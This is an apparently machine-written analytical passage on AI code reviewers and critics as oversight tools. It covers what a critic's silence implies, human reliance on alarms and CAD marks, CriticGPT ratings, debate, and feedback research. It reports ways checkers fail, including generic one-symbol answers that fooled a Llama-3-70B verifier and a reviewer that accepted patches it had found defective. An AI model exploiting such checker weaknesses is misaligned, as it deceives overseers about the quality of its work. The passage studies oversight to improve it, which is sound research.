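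The quality of a critic's flags is a poor guide to its detection rate. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers on changes with known defects, reports that 78.0% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful but that it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. The best systems detected about a third. If half of all changes were defective and there were no false flags, an unflagged change would still have a 48% chance of being defective with a reviewer that catches 8.1% of defects, and a 40% chance with one that catches a third. A developer who finds the comments useful may well trust unflagged changes more than is warranted.

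Some checks do justify that trust. *FormaFin* (2026) describes a system that turns clauses of financial agreements into formulas and uses them to check language models' answers. One untuned model answered only 24.1% of the questions correctly, a prior close to the one on CodeContests, but 99.0% of the answers that passed the check were correct.

A critic that raises many false flags wastes correct work, but the outputs it leaves unflagged can still be mostly correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, and a scoring model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The two tests used different data, but if half of the answers were wrong in each case, 29% of those the language model accepted would be wrong, compared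 with 3% for the scoring model.

Some checks show the reverse of the asymmetry that Xu, He and colleagues describe. The model-written test suites in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) accepted only 4–44% of correct programs, but almost everything they accepted was correct, so their acceptances were more reliable than their rejections. But strictness alone doesn't make acceptance reliable. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, these checkers accepted 21.1–70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2–96.3% of invalid ones. A checker at the bottom of both ranges would accept valid and invalid solutions about equally often, so its acceptance would be almost no evidence that a solution was valid.

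A critic's detection rate also varies with what it reviews. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's code reviewer consistently caught a larger share of known issues in human-written code than in Codex's, and that reducing its compute hurt its performance more on Codex's code. Other things being equal, a blank review is therefore weaker evidence that a change is correct when Codex wrote it than when a person did. The test included only issues that people had already identified, and the defects everyone missed are probably harder to find, so the measured rate is likely to be too high. Detection can also fall sharply when an output exploits a weakness in the checker. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which answers consisting of a single symbol or a generic opening phrase got past Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time on average.

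### Three meanings of silence

Of the possible reasons for a blank beside a line of the grading function, three matter here: checked and correct, checked and missed, and not checked. (A real defect that the critic suspected but didn't report counts as missed.)

The detection rate *h* combines two kinds of failure: overlooking a defect in an examined line and never examining the line. If a critic examines a share *c* of the lines and catches a share *s* of the defects in them, then *h* = *c* × *s*. A critic that examines every line and catches 45% of the defects has the same detection rate as one that examines half the lines and catches 90% of the defects in them. If one line in five is defective and there are no false flags, an unflagged line has a 12% chance of being defective under either critic. For the critic that examines half the lines, that 12% is an average of 2.4% for the lines it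 checked and 20% for the others. Positive annotations, or just a list of the lines examined, would show which lines are which, but a defect-only record doesn't.

The ZebraLogic check is a clear case of partial coverage. In each puzzle, the solver must assign features to houses using a list of clues. The check tests whether the answer has the right format and uses permitted values, but not whether it satisfies the clues, so an answer that breaks them can still pass.

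When an AI reviewer misses a problem, it is harder to tell whether the cause is poor coverage or poor detection. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* examined reviews of instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. Of Codex's 446 reviews, 141 were single-sentence dismissals that never engaged with the instructions. But products that did engage with them caught no more than 3.9% of what human reviewers had caught, so reading the material was not enough.

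A reviewer can also accept an output despite finding a defect in it. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model, on its high-effort setting, accepted 28 incorrect software patches but named the defect in 16 of those reviews. A supervisor who saw only the verdicts would have counted all 28 as missed defects.

Commercial tools separate some of these cases. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a tool that labels a completed review with no findings as having detected no issues, and gives an interrupted one a title such as "Code review timed out". Both end with the same neutral status on GitHub, so neither blocks the change, and a developer who checks only whether the change can go ahead won't see the difference. A "no issues" result is also limited in scope, because by default the tool doesn't look for missing tests, and teams can tell it to post nothing about certain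 files.

### What the critic would have reported

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a buyer has to interpret what a seller leaves out. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a "persuasion game" in which a salesman has data about a product and can withhold any of it but cannot falsify it. Suppose the product scored 3, 6 or 9 on a test. A salesman with a 9 will show it, because buyers would otherwise suspect a lower score. Buyers know this, so they take silence to mean a 6 at best, which gives a salesman with a 6 a reason to show it too. Only the 3s remain hidden, so buyers treat silence as a 3. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything relevant to the buyer's decision.

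A critic reports bad news, so its silence can be good news. Milgrom gives the comparable example of a system with an unknown failure rate, for which a period without failure is good news. He defines a signal as good news if it becomes more likely as quality rises. A critic's silence meets this definition exactly when *h* is greater than *f*.

The meaning of silence depends on what the reader believes the reporter would have reported. Milgrom's full-disclosure result assumes that the buyer can detect any withholding and can verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know". Without that assumption, the result can fail. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits Dye (1985) with the case in which buyers are unsure whether the seller has any information, so they can't tell withholding from ignorance. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence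 Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a hedge fund that hides poor returns by pretending to have a shorter trading record. A supervisor whose record lists only defects has the same difficulty interpreting silence.

Limits on how much can be reported also change what an omission means. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer infers that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The same reasoning applies to a critic that reports at most five defects, the most severe first. If it reports five, there may be others, but none that it considered worse than the fifth. If it reports three, it found only three. A reader has to know about the limit to draw either conclusion.

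Occasional approval can even make silence a bad sign. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a platform that sometimes tells a forecaster when a colleague agrees with her but never when a colleague disagrees. If colleagues agree 80% of the time and the platform reports half of the agreements, silence raises the chance of disagreement from 20% to 33%. A critic that marks only some correct lines could likewise cast doubt on those it skips.

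These models assume that readers draw the right inference. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which many people were not suspicious enough of withheld information unless they got repeated feedback.

### Why counting flags ranks outputs wrongly

A supervisor who doesn't know what to make of the blanks may simply count the flags. That penalises long outputs. Take a 500-line program with 5 defective lines and a 20-line program that also has 5. Suppose the critic flags 80% of defective lines and 1% of correct ones. The expected numbers of flags are

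500 lines: 5 × 0.8 + 495 × 0.01 ≈ 9

20 lines: 5 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.01 ≈ 4.

The long program is 99% correct and gets about nine flags, while the short one is 75% correct and gets about four. More than half of the long program's flags are false because it has so many correct lines that can be flagged by mistake.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* shows how much length matters in practice. The reviewer it describes flagged an average of 7.5 issues on changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 on changes of fewer than 50. The large changes got 15 times as many flags but fewer per line (fewer than 7.5 per 1,000 lines, compared with more than 10 for the small changes).

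Dividing the count by length corrects most of this error without any positive annotations. The raw count can still be useful, for example in estimating how long the work will take, since both invented programs need five repairs.

An unflagged program is also more likely to contain a defect if it is longer. Suppose each line independently has a 1% chance of being defective, and the critic is the same as before. If the critic flags nothing, the chance that a defect remains is about 4% for a 20-line program and about 64% for a 500-line program.

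## How people respond to flags and to their absence

Those calculations show how much people should trust a flag or its absence, but people may trust either one more or less than that. Psychologists have studied this mismatch for decades with alarms, which, like critics, report problems and are otherwise silent.

### Compliance and reliance

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two responses to a warning system. *Compliance* is acting on a warning, and *reliance* is taking no action or precautions when there is none. A teacher is complying if she rewrites line 6 of the grading function because the critic flagged it, and relying if she skips checking line 2 because the critic did not flag it.

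An ideal user would separately base compliance with warnings on the share that are true, which is a critic's precision, and reliance on silence on how often that silence is justified, which the formula for silence gives. If an alarm never misses anything, its silence is safe no matter how many false alarms it produces.

Real users adjust only partly to the accuracy of their warnings. In an earlier experiment, *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), Meyer gave students a visual detection task and a warning indicator whose accuracy differed between groups. The students took some account of that accuracy, but they kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment.

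In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested how each kind of error affects each response. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. On half of the 80 trials the gauge left its safe range, and the students had to press a key as soon as they noticed. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had faulty alarms, and the researchers told them which kind of error to expect. In the table, *d′* measures how well the students told failures from normal readings, with 0 meaning not at all.

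| Alarm | Alarms that were true | Silences that were right | Response time when a true alarm sounded | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.91 s (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Misses affected only students' reliance on the alarm's silence. Those with the miss-prone alarm responded to its rare warnings as fast as the group with the perfect alarm, but they kept watching the gauge and accepted the alarm's silence for only 5% of the failures it missed.

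Students whose alarm sometimes gave false alarms took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with a perfect alarm. Their joystick work suffered even on trials when no alarm sounded, which suggests they kept checking the gauge although the alarm never missed a failure. They also detected failures less well than students who had no alarm.

The checking may have been rational. This alarm sounded on 72 of 80 trials, so a student might have looked at the gauge early to be ready to judge the next alarm. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but doubt it, because these students were slower to decide when an alarm came. Each group also had only eight people.

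For a supervisor, false flags are more a problem of wasted effort than of danger. Someone who has chased several imaginary bugs may start rechecking every line the critic didn't flag, even if the critic hardly ever misses a defect.

In that experiment, silence was the only all-clear signal. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, tested a signal closer to a positive annotation. Sixty students judged whether blurred grids of digits contained a 3, which half of the grids did. Before each image, they saw either a red cue for "threat" or a green cue for "no threat". In two of the four groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, and these two groups differed only in how accurate the red cues were.

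When red cues were right 95% of the time, students relied on the green ones and were more willing to answer "no threat" after a green cue than with no cue. When red cues were right only 75% of the time, the researchers found no reliance on green cues, even though green was still right 90% of the time and students could have learned this from the feedback they got after every image. In the other two groups, green cues were right either 95% or 75% of the time, and this made no difference to how students responded to red cues.

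If this finding carries over to annotations of AI outputs, a critic that raises many false flags would gain little from marking correct lines, because readers would discount those marks too. It may not carry over, because a green cue covered a whole image and came without a reason, whereas a good annotation gives the reader something to check. The students also relied on the cues too little, since every group would have done better by simply copying them.

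The evidence on false alarms is also mixed. In the driving experiments reported in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings at both high and low reliability. The paper also cites a simulator study in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

### Unmarked regions on a mammogram

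Breast screening is a real-world example. Since the late 1990s, some clinics have used *computer-aided detection* (CAD), software that marks suspicious regions on a mammogram (a breast X-ray) and leaves the rest unmarked. A clinician, called a reader, decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The designers meant the marks only as prompts to look again. If a reader had already decided on a recall, the absence of marks was not supposed to change that decision.

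*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared 20 readers who judged 60 cases with the software's output and 19 who later judged the same cases without it. The researchers chose the 30 cases that contained cancer so that the output was wrong for half of them, an unusually large share. The readers with CAD caught a significantly smaller share of the cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly.

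We would expect this result if readers treat an unmarked region as cleared. But the two groups were made up of different people, and the researchers ran the second study only to clarify unexpected results from the first. The set also can't show whether CAD does harm overall, because it contained so many software errors, and the software marks more of the cancers in ordinary use.

Other studies found that CAD helped on average or made no difference. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that the original readers had judged negative. Of the women screened, 31 developed cancer before their next screening, and the software marked the site of the cancer in 16 of those cases. With its help, the radiologists recalled 42.1% of the cancer cases instead of 32.2%, and 17 of the 19 improved. They also recalled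 23.9% of the healthy cases instead of 16.9%.

Pooling all the readings gives a *d′* of about 0.50 without the software and 0.51 with it. By that rough measure, the marks made radiologists readier to recall patients but hardly any better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The software had put at least one mark on 73 of the 89 healthy cases, which gave radiologists many reasons for suspicion. Assisted reviewers could similarly report more defects because they have become readier to report them, without getting much better at telling defects from correct work.

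It is natural to blame complacency when a reader misses an unmarked cancer. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, think this is too simple, partly because the effects in their own data coexisted with readers' stated mistrust of the software. They describe several other routes to the same mistake:

- Readers learn, correctly, that an unmarked region is less likely to contain cancer, and so they search it less.
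- A screening programme can only handle so many recalls. If the software prompts more of them, readers may demand stronger signs before recalling a woman on their own initiative.
- Checking many false marks takes time and attention away from the rest of the image.
- A true mark in a cluster of obviously false ones may look false too, so that a reader misses a cancer the software did find.

The remedy depends on which of these is at work. Requiring readers to record a provisional decision before they see the marks should protect the search, but Alberdi and colleagues warn that it would not help if the main problem is a raised threshold, and that it could add to time pressure. Laboratory results favour delaying the marks. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), participants missed fewer cancers when they used the software's marks to confirm their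 search than when the marks appeared automatically, with no increase in false alarms.

Marking healthy regions as "checked and clear" would probably not help much with CAD software. The software analyses the whole image, so a reader can already take an unmarked region to mean that it found nothing there. An explicit mark would mostly give readers more reason to skip the region, which is how they overlook a cancer that the software has missed. Positive annotations are more useful from a critic that may have examined only part of the output.

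Some of the effect may also be specific to images. Patterson and Kunar (2024) point out in *The message matters* that bright marks capture attention and cover some of the tissue, neither of which applies to a written list of flags. The clinical studies also tested software that is now about two decades old. The mechanisms that Alberdi and colleagues describe could well operate with current AI readers, but the effect sizes shouldn't be applied to them, because those depend on how often the software errs and in which direction.

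### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

Critiques can considerably change how supervisors judge a language model's answers. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT, without the search step that forces it to produce criticisms, on a large number of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique available. In 24% of these reviews, the contractor judged that the critique identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

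The two percentages describe different sets of answers, so they don't show that critiques made people four times as good at noticing defects. Some of the gap probably comes from real defects that an unaided rater would have overlooked, since CriticGPT finds many bugs that people miss.

The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, and these were probably worse than average already. Suppose an unaided second rater would mark down 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, and the critic reports a problem in 250 of the 1,000, including all 60. Raters would then mark down 60 of the 250, or 24%, even if they never read the critiques. No real critic sorts answers that well, so selection is unlikely to explain the whole result. Selection would still be useful, because a company could use it to decide which answers to recheck, but it would not show that reading a critique improves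 anyone's judgment.

The critique itself could also have lowered the rating, because a rater who reads a confident account of a problem may mark the answer down even if the problem is trivial or doesn't exist. CriticGPT invents problems fairly often. The contractors did not substantially reduce their ratings for about three quarters of the criticised answers, so they were not simply deferring to the critiques. But these answers had no planted bugs to check the critiques against, so the percentages alone can't show how many of the reductions were deserved. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge more generally that critics may introduce consistent new biases into training labels.

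An experiment could separate these explanations. Two groups would rate the same criticised answers, one with the critiques and one without, and experts would then determine which answers were defective. Selection could not explain a difference between the groups' ratings, because both groups would see the same answers. A difference on defective answers would measure how much the critiques help, and a difference on sound answers would measure how much they mislead. A third group could see the critiques together with positive annotations, which would directly test whether marking what is correct helps.

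In the same project, contractors who started their critiques from a CriticGPT draft often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. The finished critiques were no more comprehensive than the model's. The contractors may have judged the model's comments carefully but assumed that whatever it left unflagged was correct. There may also have been little left to find, or they may have lacked the knowledge to find it.

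### One-sided and two-sided help

A critique presents only the case against an output. Several experiments have compared one-sided help with help that presents more than one side, reporting accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. But in most of them, the one-sided help supports the AI's conclusion, which may be favourable or unfavourable.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), five groups of 16 people judged whether claims were true. Each person judged 20 claims, which people had written to be hard to verify. One group read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, another read its arguments for and against each claim, and a third read only Wikipedia passages. Jain and colleagues (2025) included a similar comparison in their study of fact-checking displays. One group saw two complete write-ups side by side, one arguing that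 a sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

Two studies offered people a choice of answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation, for 191 questions on which the model had low confidence. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, many of them about oversight questions such as whether a model is being deceptive or an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Their first method showed up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model in random order, with a rationale for each. Their second split the question into parts and had Google's Gemini fill in the parts it was confident about.

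The table shows how people's accuracy changed from working without help.

| Study | Help shown | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* | Verdict and explanation | 61% → 87% | 49% → 35% |
| Same | Arguments for and against | 61% → 73% | 49% → 56% |
| Same | Wikipedia passages | 61% → 79% | 49% → 54% |
| Jain and colleagues | Verdicts, reasons and evidence | 71.3% → 86% | Significantly worse |
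| Same | Two opposed write-ups | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Same | Search results and evidence only | 71.3% → 79.3% | 61.5% → 64.0% (not significant) |
| Xu and colleagues | Two candidate answers | Up 17.4 points | Up 5.3 points (not significant) |
| Shi and colleagues | Up to three candidate answers | Up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Same | Question split into parts | Up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

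Arguing both sides removes the harm that a wrong verdict does, but it also removes much or all of the help that a right one gives. Whether the trade is worth making depends on how often the AI is right. With the 2023 figures, the two methods break even when

0.87*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) = 0.73*p* + 0.56(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of cases in which the AI is right. This gives *p* = 0.6. ChatGPT's explanations were right 78% of the time, so people did better overall with the one-sided version. Two-sided help would have paid only with an adviser that was right less than 60% of the time. The exact threshold belongs to that experiment, but the general point is bad news for two-sided help as models improve, unless people use it mainly on cases where the model is unsure.

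People lose accuracy with two-sided help because they have to choose between the sides, and a language model can argue well for the wrong one. One claim in the 2023 study falsely ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. He ranked fifth, but ChatGPT's supporting argument simply stated that he was third, which misled some participants. In about 42% of the reasons they gave, participants said they chose whichever side seemed more convincing. In another 27%, the two arguments agreed, a useful sign that the model couldn't argue for the other side.

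In the study by Jain and colleagues, the opposed write-ups had no reliable effect in either direction, and the researchers suggest that raters may have ignored them. Evidence without a verdict was the only display that significantly helped when the AI was right and showed no sign of harm when it was wrong. The Wikipedia passages in the 2023 study had much the same effect, but people needed about two and a half minutes per claim to read them, compared with one minute for an explanation.

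#### Showing alternatives

The two studies from 2026 reached different results on whether alternatives protect people from a wrong answer. When the AI was wrong, Xu and colleagues found no harm, while Shi and colleagues found a large drop in accuracy. This may partly be because Xu and colleagues showed help only where the model had low confidence. The wrong answers there may have been less persuasive, and unaided people were right on only 28.4% of these questions, so they had little accuracy to lose. The studies also used different models and tasks. Shi and colleagues caution that their figures are observational comparisons between conditions and do not establish that the help caused the drop.

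The data suggest why a correct alternative may not be enough. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of spotting deception and 16% of the time on a test about values. Picking at random would have been right at least a third of the time. Sonnet's top answer probably came with a persuasive rationale, or was one that people found plausible anyway. The raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked first, so they were not deferring to its ranking.

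The figures on unsafe plans are the most worrying for oversight. People correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans in one dataset without help, but 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the divided questions. Their accuracy on safe plans went up, which suggests that the help made them more willing to accept plans. Accuracy across all items changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with divided questions, so anyone who looked only at the average would have missed the change.

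#### Debate against a single adviser

Two-sided help looks better in research on debate. Recchia and colleagues summarise three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which judges reached more accurate decisions after a debate between two AI agents than after hearing from a single agent. The judges were people in some of the studies and language models in others.

The comparison favors debate more than it seems to. The experimenters assigned the single adviser at random to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer, so it would be right only about half of the time. In the fact-checking figures, two-sided help already works better when the adviser is right less than 60% of the time. Many of the experiments also used questions about stories that the judges couldn't read in full, and Jain and colleagues interpret the earlier research as showing that debate helps only when the debaters know something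 the judge doesn't. Recchia and colleagues note that few studies check whether judges who reject a wrong answer have found what is actually wrong with it.

#### What this implies for a record of flags

A critic that reports only defects always advises against the output, even when the output is sound. If people respond to it as they did to the one-sided explanations, flags should make them better at rejecting flawed outputs and worse at accepting sound ones, and favourable marks should do the reverse. This is an inference from experiments on somewhat different kinds of help, but it would mean that adding positive annotations mostly replaces false rejections with false acceptances. The annotations would help where most outputs are sound and a false rejection has serious consequences. They could make a supervisor worse at catching rare, dangerous defects.

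Assistance became less useful as raters gained experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment after the same pool of raters had gained practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence display, which had helped before, no longer made a significant difference. The display with the AI's verdicts and confidence now made raters significantly less accurate than no assistance.

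## Hattie and Timperley's model of feedback and the evidence on praise

A supervisor reads comments on someone else's work, whereas students read comments on their own. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how such comments affect students' performance. The best-known review of this research in education is *The Power of Feedback* (Hattie and Timperley, 2007). It reports that praise does little for learning, which counts against marking what is correct if the marks amount to praise. It also reports that feedback works better on correct responses than on incorrect ones. If that were true, it would be a strong argument for positive annotations.

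### A gap, three questions and four levels

Hattie and Timperley define feedback as information about someone's performance or understanding. Its main purpose is to reduce the gap between what a student can do now and what a goal requires. Students can close the gap by working harder, choosing better strategies or learning to find their own errors. But they can also close it by giving up on the goal, lowering it, or combining it with so many other goals that they can pick out the ones they happened to reach.

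Effective feedback answers three questions. "Where am I going?" concerns the goal, "How am I going?" concerns progress towards it, and "Where to next?" concerns the next step. Suppose a student, rather than a language model, had written the grading function. The goal is the average of all the scores except the lowest. The flags on lines 6 and 7 show part of the student's progress, and positive annotations on lines 2 to 5 would show the rest. Advice to drop the first item of the sorted list instead of the last would give the next step.

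Feedback has to address the actual goal. Hattie and Timperley describe students who get comments on spelling and presentation when the aim was to create a mood in a story. A critic makes the same mistake if it marks a program's neat variable names as correct when the teacher needs the program to calculate the right average.

Feedback can address any of these questions at four levels. The classroom examples in this table are adapted from the review.

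| Level | What the comment is about | Classroom example | Comment on the grading function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Whether the work is right, and what is missing | This essay needs more on the Treaty of Versailles | Line 6 drops the highest score |
| Process | The strategy behind the work | Revise your descriptions so that the reader can follow the finer points | Write out the sorted list before you decide which end to cut |
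| Self-regulation | How students monitor their own work | You know what the opening of an argument needs, so check your first paragraph for it | Before you hand it in, try a case you have worked out by hand |
| Self | The student as a person | You are a great student | You're a natural programmer |

According to Hattie and Timperley, comments on process and self-regulation improve deep understanding the most, and comments on the self improve it the least. Task comments help when students can use them to improve their strategies, but this happens too rarely. Their benefit often doesn't extend beyond the question the teacher commented on.

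Flags and positive annotations are both task-level comments, so the model gives no general reason to prefer one to the other. It does give a reason not to annotate everything, which is that very detailed information about small parts of a task can keep a student's attention on those parts and away from the strategy. In one experiment cited in the review, students used commands to rotate a "turtle" on a computer screen. When the feedback on each attempt was too specific, they didn't learn to build up an estimate of the rotation. They used better strategies when they got less of this feedback. A tick beside every line of a program might have a similar effect on a student.

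### How little praise does

The review draws on Hattie's database of more than 500 meta-analyses, each of which combines the results of many studies into an average. In that database, praise has an average effect size of 0.14 and corrective feedback 0.37. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who receives praise does better than about 56% of those who don't. For corrective feedback, the figure is about 64%. Both effects are below the review's benchmark of 0.40, the typical effect of influences on achievement in the database.

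Hattie and Timperley use "corrective feedback" for comments that distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the 0.37 covers confirmation as well as criticism. The contrast between 0.37 and 0.14 is therefore between information and approval, and it does not show how much of the information should be favourable.

Much of the more detailed evidence comes from *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996), a meta-analysis of experiments in and outside classrooms. Hattie and Timperley report that its 131 studies, with 12,652 participants, gave an average effect of 0.38, and that 32% of the effects were negative. (The 1996 abstract gives 0.41 for a larger set of effects, over a third of them negative.) Feedback that included praise had an average effect of 0.09, compared with 0.34 for feedback that didn't.

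That comparison is between different experiments, so praise might look worse partly because researchers tested it on different people or tasks. In these data, feedback had an average effect of 0.55 on the simpler tasks and 0.03 on very complex ones.

In 1988, Ruth Butler compared groups within one experiment, but she tested marks, not praise. According to the review, students learned more when they received only comments, but not when they received marks, with or without comments. If that result holds generally, adding a mark to useful comments could cancel their benefit. But a mark can be low as well as high, so the experiment is at best indirect evidence about praise.

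Hattie and Timperley think praise fails because it contains little information to answer any of the three questions and often draws attention away from the task. It can also send an unintended message. In experiments from around 1980, older students who saw a teacher praise a student's success inferred that the teacher thought the student had little ability, and when the teacher criticised a failure, they inferred that the teacher thought the student had high ability. Younger students took both praise and criticism at face value.

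Hattie and Timperley suspect that the meta-analyses don't always separate praise unrelated to the work, such as "Good girl," from praise for applying a particular concept, which shows a student what to do again. They expect the second kind to help more, though still to a limited extent. A low average for praise is therefore weak evidence against an annotation that names a correct step and explains it.

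Students like praise. In one survey, only 10% of adolescents wanted teachers to say nothing when they did well. But Hattie and Timperley warn against confusing wanting feedback with benefiting from it. Likewise, if users preferred AI critiques that begin with a compliment, that would not show that the compliment improved anything.

### Correct responses or correct solutions

The review appears to support marking what is correct because of two averages it credits to Kluger and DeNisi, an effect of 0.43 for feedback labelled "'Tis correct" and 0.25 for feedback labelled "'Tis incorrect". Hattie and Timperley conclude that feedback is more effective when it provides information on correct responses. On this reading, a teacher would achieve more by confirming line 2 than by flagging line 6.

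The labels are probably wrong. Kluger and DeNisi appear to have coded whether the feedback supplied the correct solution, so 0.43 would be the average for feedback that did and 0.25 for feedback that didn't. That would match most of the neighbouring entries, which are yes-or-no questions about what the feedback contained, such as whether it included praise or described changes since the last attempt. It would also fit the statement in the abstract of the 1996 paper that whether feedback is favourable or unfavourable does not explain why it so often lowers performance. Later in their review, Hattie and Timperley report Kluger and DeNisi's observation that both positive and negative feedback can help.

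A critique can flag an error without a solution ("Line 6 is wrong") or with one ("Line 6 is wrong, and should drop the first score instead of the last"). If the variable was whether the feedback gave the correct solution, the second comment belongs with the feedback that averaged 0.43, even though it is entirely negative. The two averages would then be a reason to include fixes in critiques, but would have no bearing on whether to mark correct lines.

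Even with the review's labels, the figures would be poor evidence for positive annotations. They would compare feedback on right answers with feedback on wrong ones, mostly across different experiments, but a designer needs to know whether people who already receive corrections gain anything when someone also confirms what they got right.

### Whether it matters if feedback is positive or negative

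Kluger and DeNisi propose that feedback works by redirecting attention, which could explain why some feedback is harmful even if negativity isn't the cause. Feedback helps most when it directs attention to the task and how to do it, and less as attention shifts towards the self. This would explain why praise does so little despite being favourable. It would also explain the negative average effect (−0.14) of feedback designed to discourage people, and the low average effect of feedback that seriously threatened self-esteem (0.08, against 0.47 when the threat was small).

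Hattie and Timperley take a similar view. They argue that the effects of positive and negative feedback depend more on the level of a comment than on its sign:

- **Task.** Both signs can help, but telling students that they are wrong is of little use without information about what to do next time.
- **Self-regulation.** The effect depends on the student. Compared with negative feedback, positive feedback increases motivation for things people want to do and reduces it for things they have to do. Students with little confidence may respond to an early success by working to fix remaining weaknesses, or by avoiding further tests that could spoil it.
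- **Self.** Negative comments have more impact than positive ones, although people often reject criticism that conflicts with how they see themselves.

The review cites no experiment that varied level and sign together, so the claim that level matters *more* is a judgment based on many separate findings rather than a direct comparison. There is stronger evidence that sign alone is a poor guide, because Kluger and DeNisi looked for a pattern across hundreds of effects.

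This weakens the common objection that critique-only oversight is bad because a list of faults is negative. A purely negative critique can be good feedback if it is specific and explains how to fix each defect. The stronger objection is that critique-only oversight omits information about what is correct. A student who hears only about lines 6 and 7 might decide that the whole approach was wrong and rewrite line 2, which was fine. Hattie and Timperley mention this kind of information when they explain "Where to next?", which can include telling students what they do and don't understand.

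Much of the research on positive and negative feedback concerns self-esteem, confidence and commitment, which affect how students react to comments on their own work. A supervisor reading a critique of a model's program has much less at stake personally. The studies also measured whether people's performance improved, whereas a supervisor has to judge an output's quality accurately.

### The 2020 reanalysis

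The 2007 review gives an overall average effect of 0.79 for feedback, about twice the typical effect in Hattie's database. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) checked that result in *The Power of Feedback Revisited* by going back to the individual studies behind 32 earlier meta-analyses. They kept 435 studies, with 994 effects and about 61,000 participants. The average effect was 0.55, and 17% of the effects were negative. Removing 35 extreme values lowered the average to 0.48.

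They also sorted some of the effects by how much information the feedback contained.

| Kind of feedback | What it gives the learner | Number of effects | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | A pleasant or unpleasant consequence, with very little information | 39 | 0.24 |
| Corrective | Whether the answer is right, typically with the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 |
| High-information | The same, plus information that helps learners regulate their own work | 42 | 0.99 |

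An effect of 0.99 would put the average learner who received the feedback ahead of about 84% of the comparison group. The order of the three kinds supports the 2007 model, and the differences between them are too large to attribute to chance. But these averages also come from different studies, and Wisniewski and colleagues defined and coded the categories from the articles' abstracts. The comparison includes only about a third of the effects. High-information feedback also combines several elements, so its average can't show which of them helped, or whether confirming correct steps contributed anything.

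Feedback can also be less effective when it includes more information. In a 1985 experiment described in the 2007 review, students answered multiple-choice questions about reading passages. Those who received only the correct answer did better later than those who also received explanations of why the other options were wrong. The experimenters suggested that discussing the errors may have made them easier to remember.

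The average of 0.48 may still be too high. Studies with a control group averaged 0.42, while those that only compared the same learners before and after feedback averaged 0.63. Learners may improve between two tests for reasons unrelated to feedback. Journal articles averaged 0.49 and dissertations 0.36, which suggests that researchers were less likely to publish disappointing results. The evidence is also fairly old, with a median publication year of 1985.

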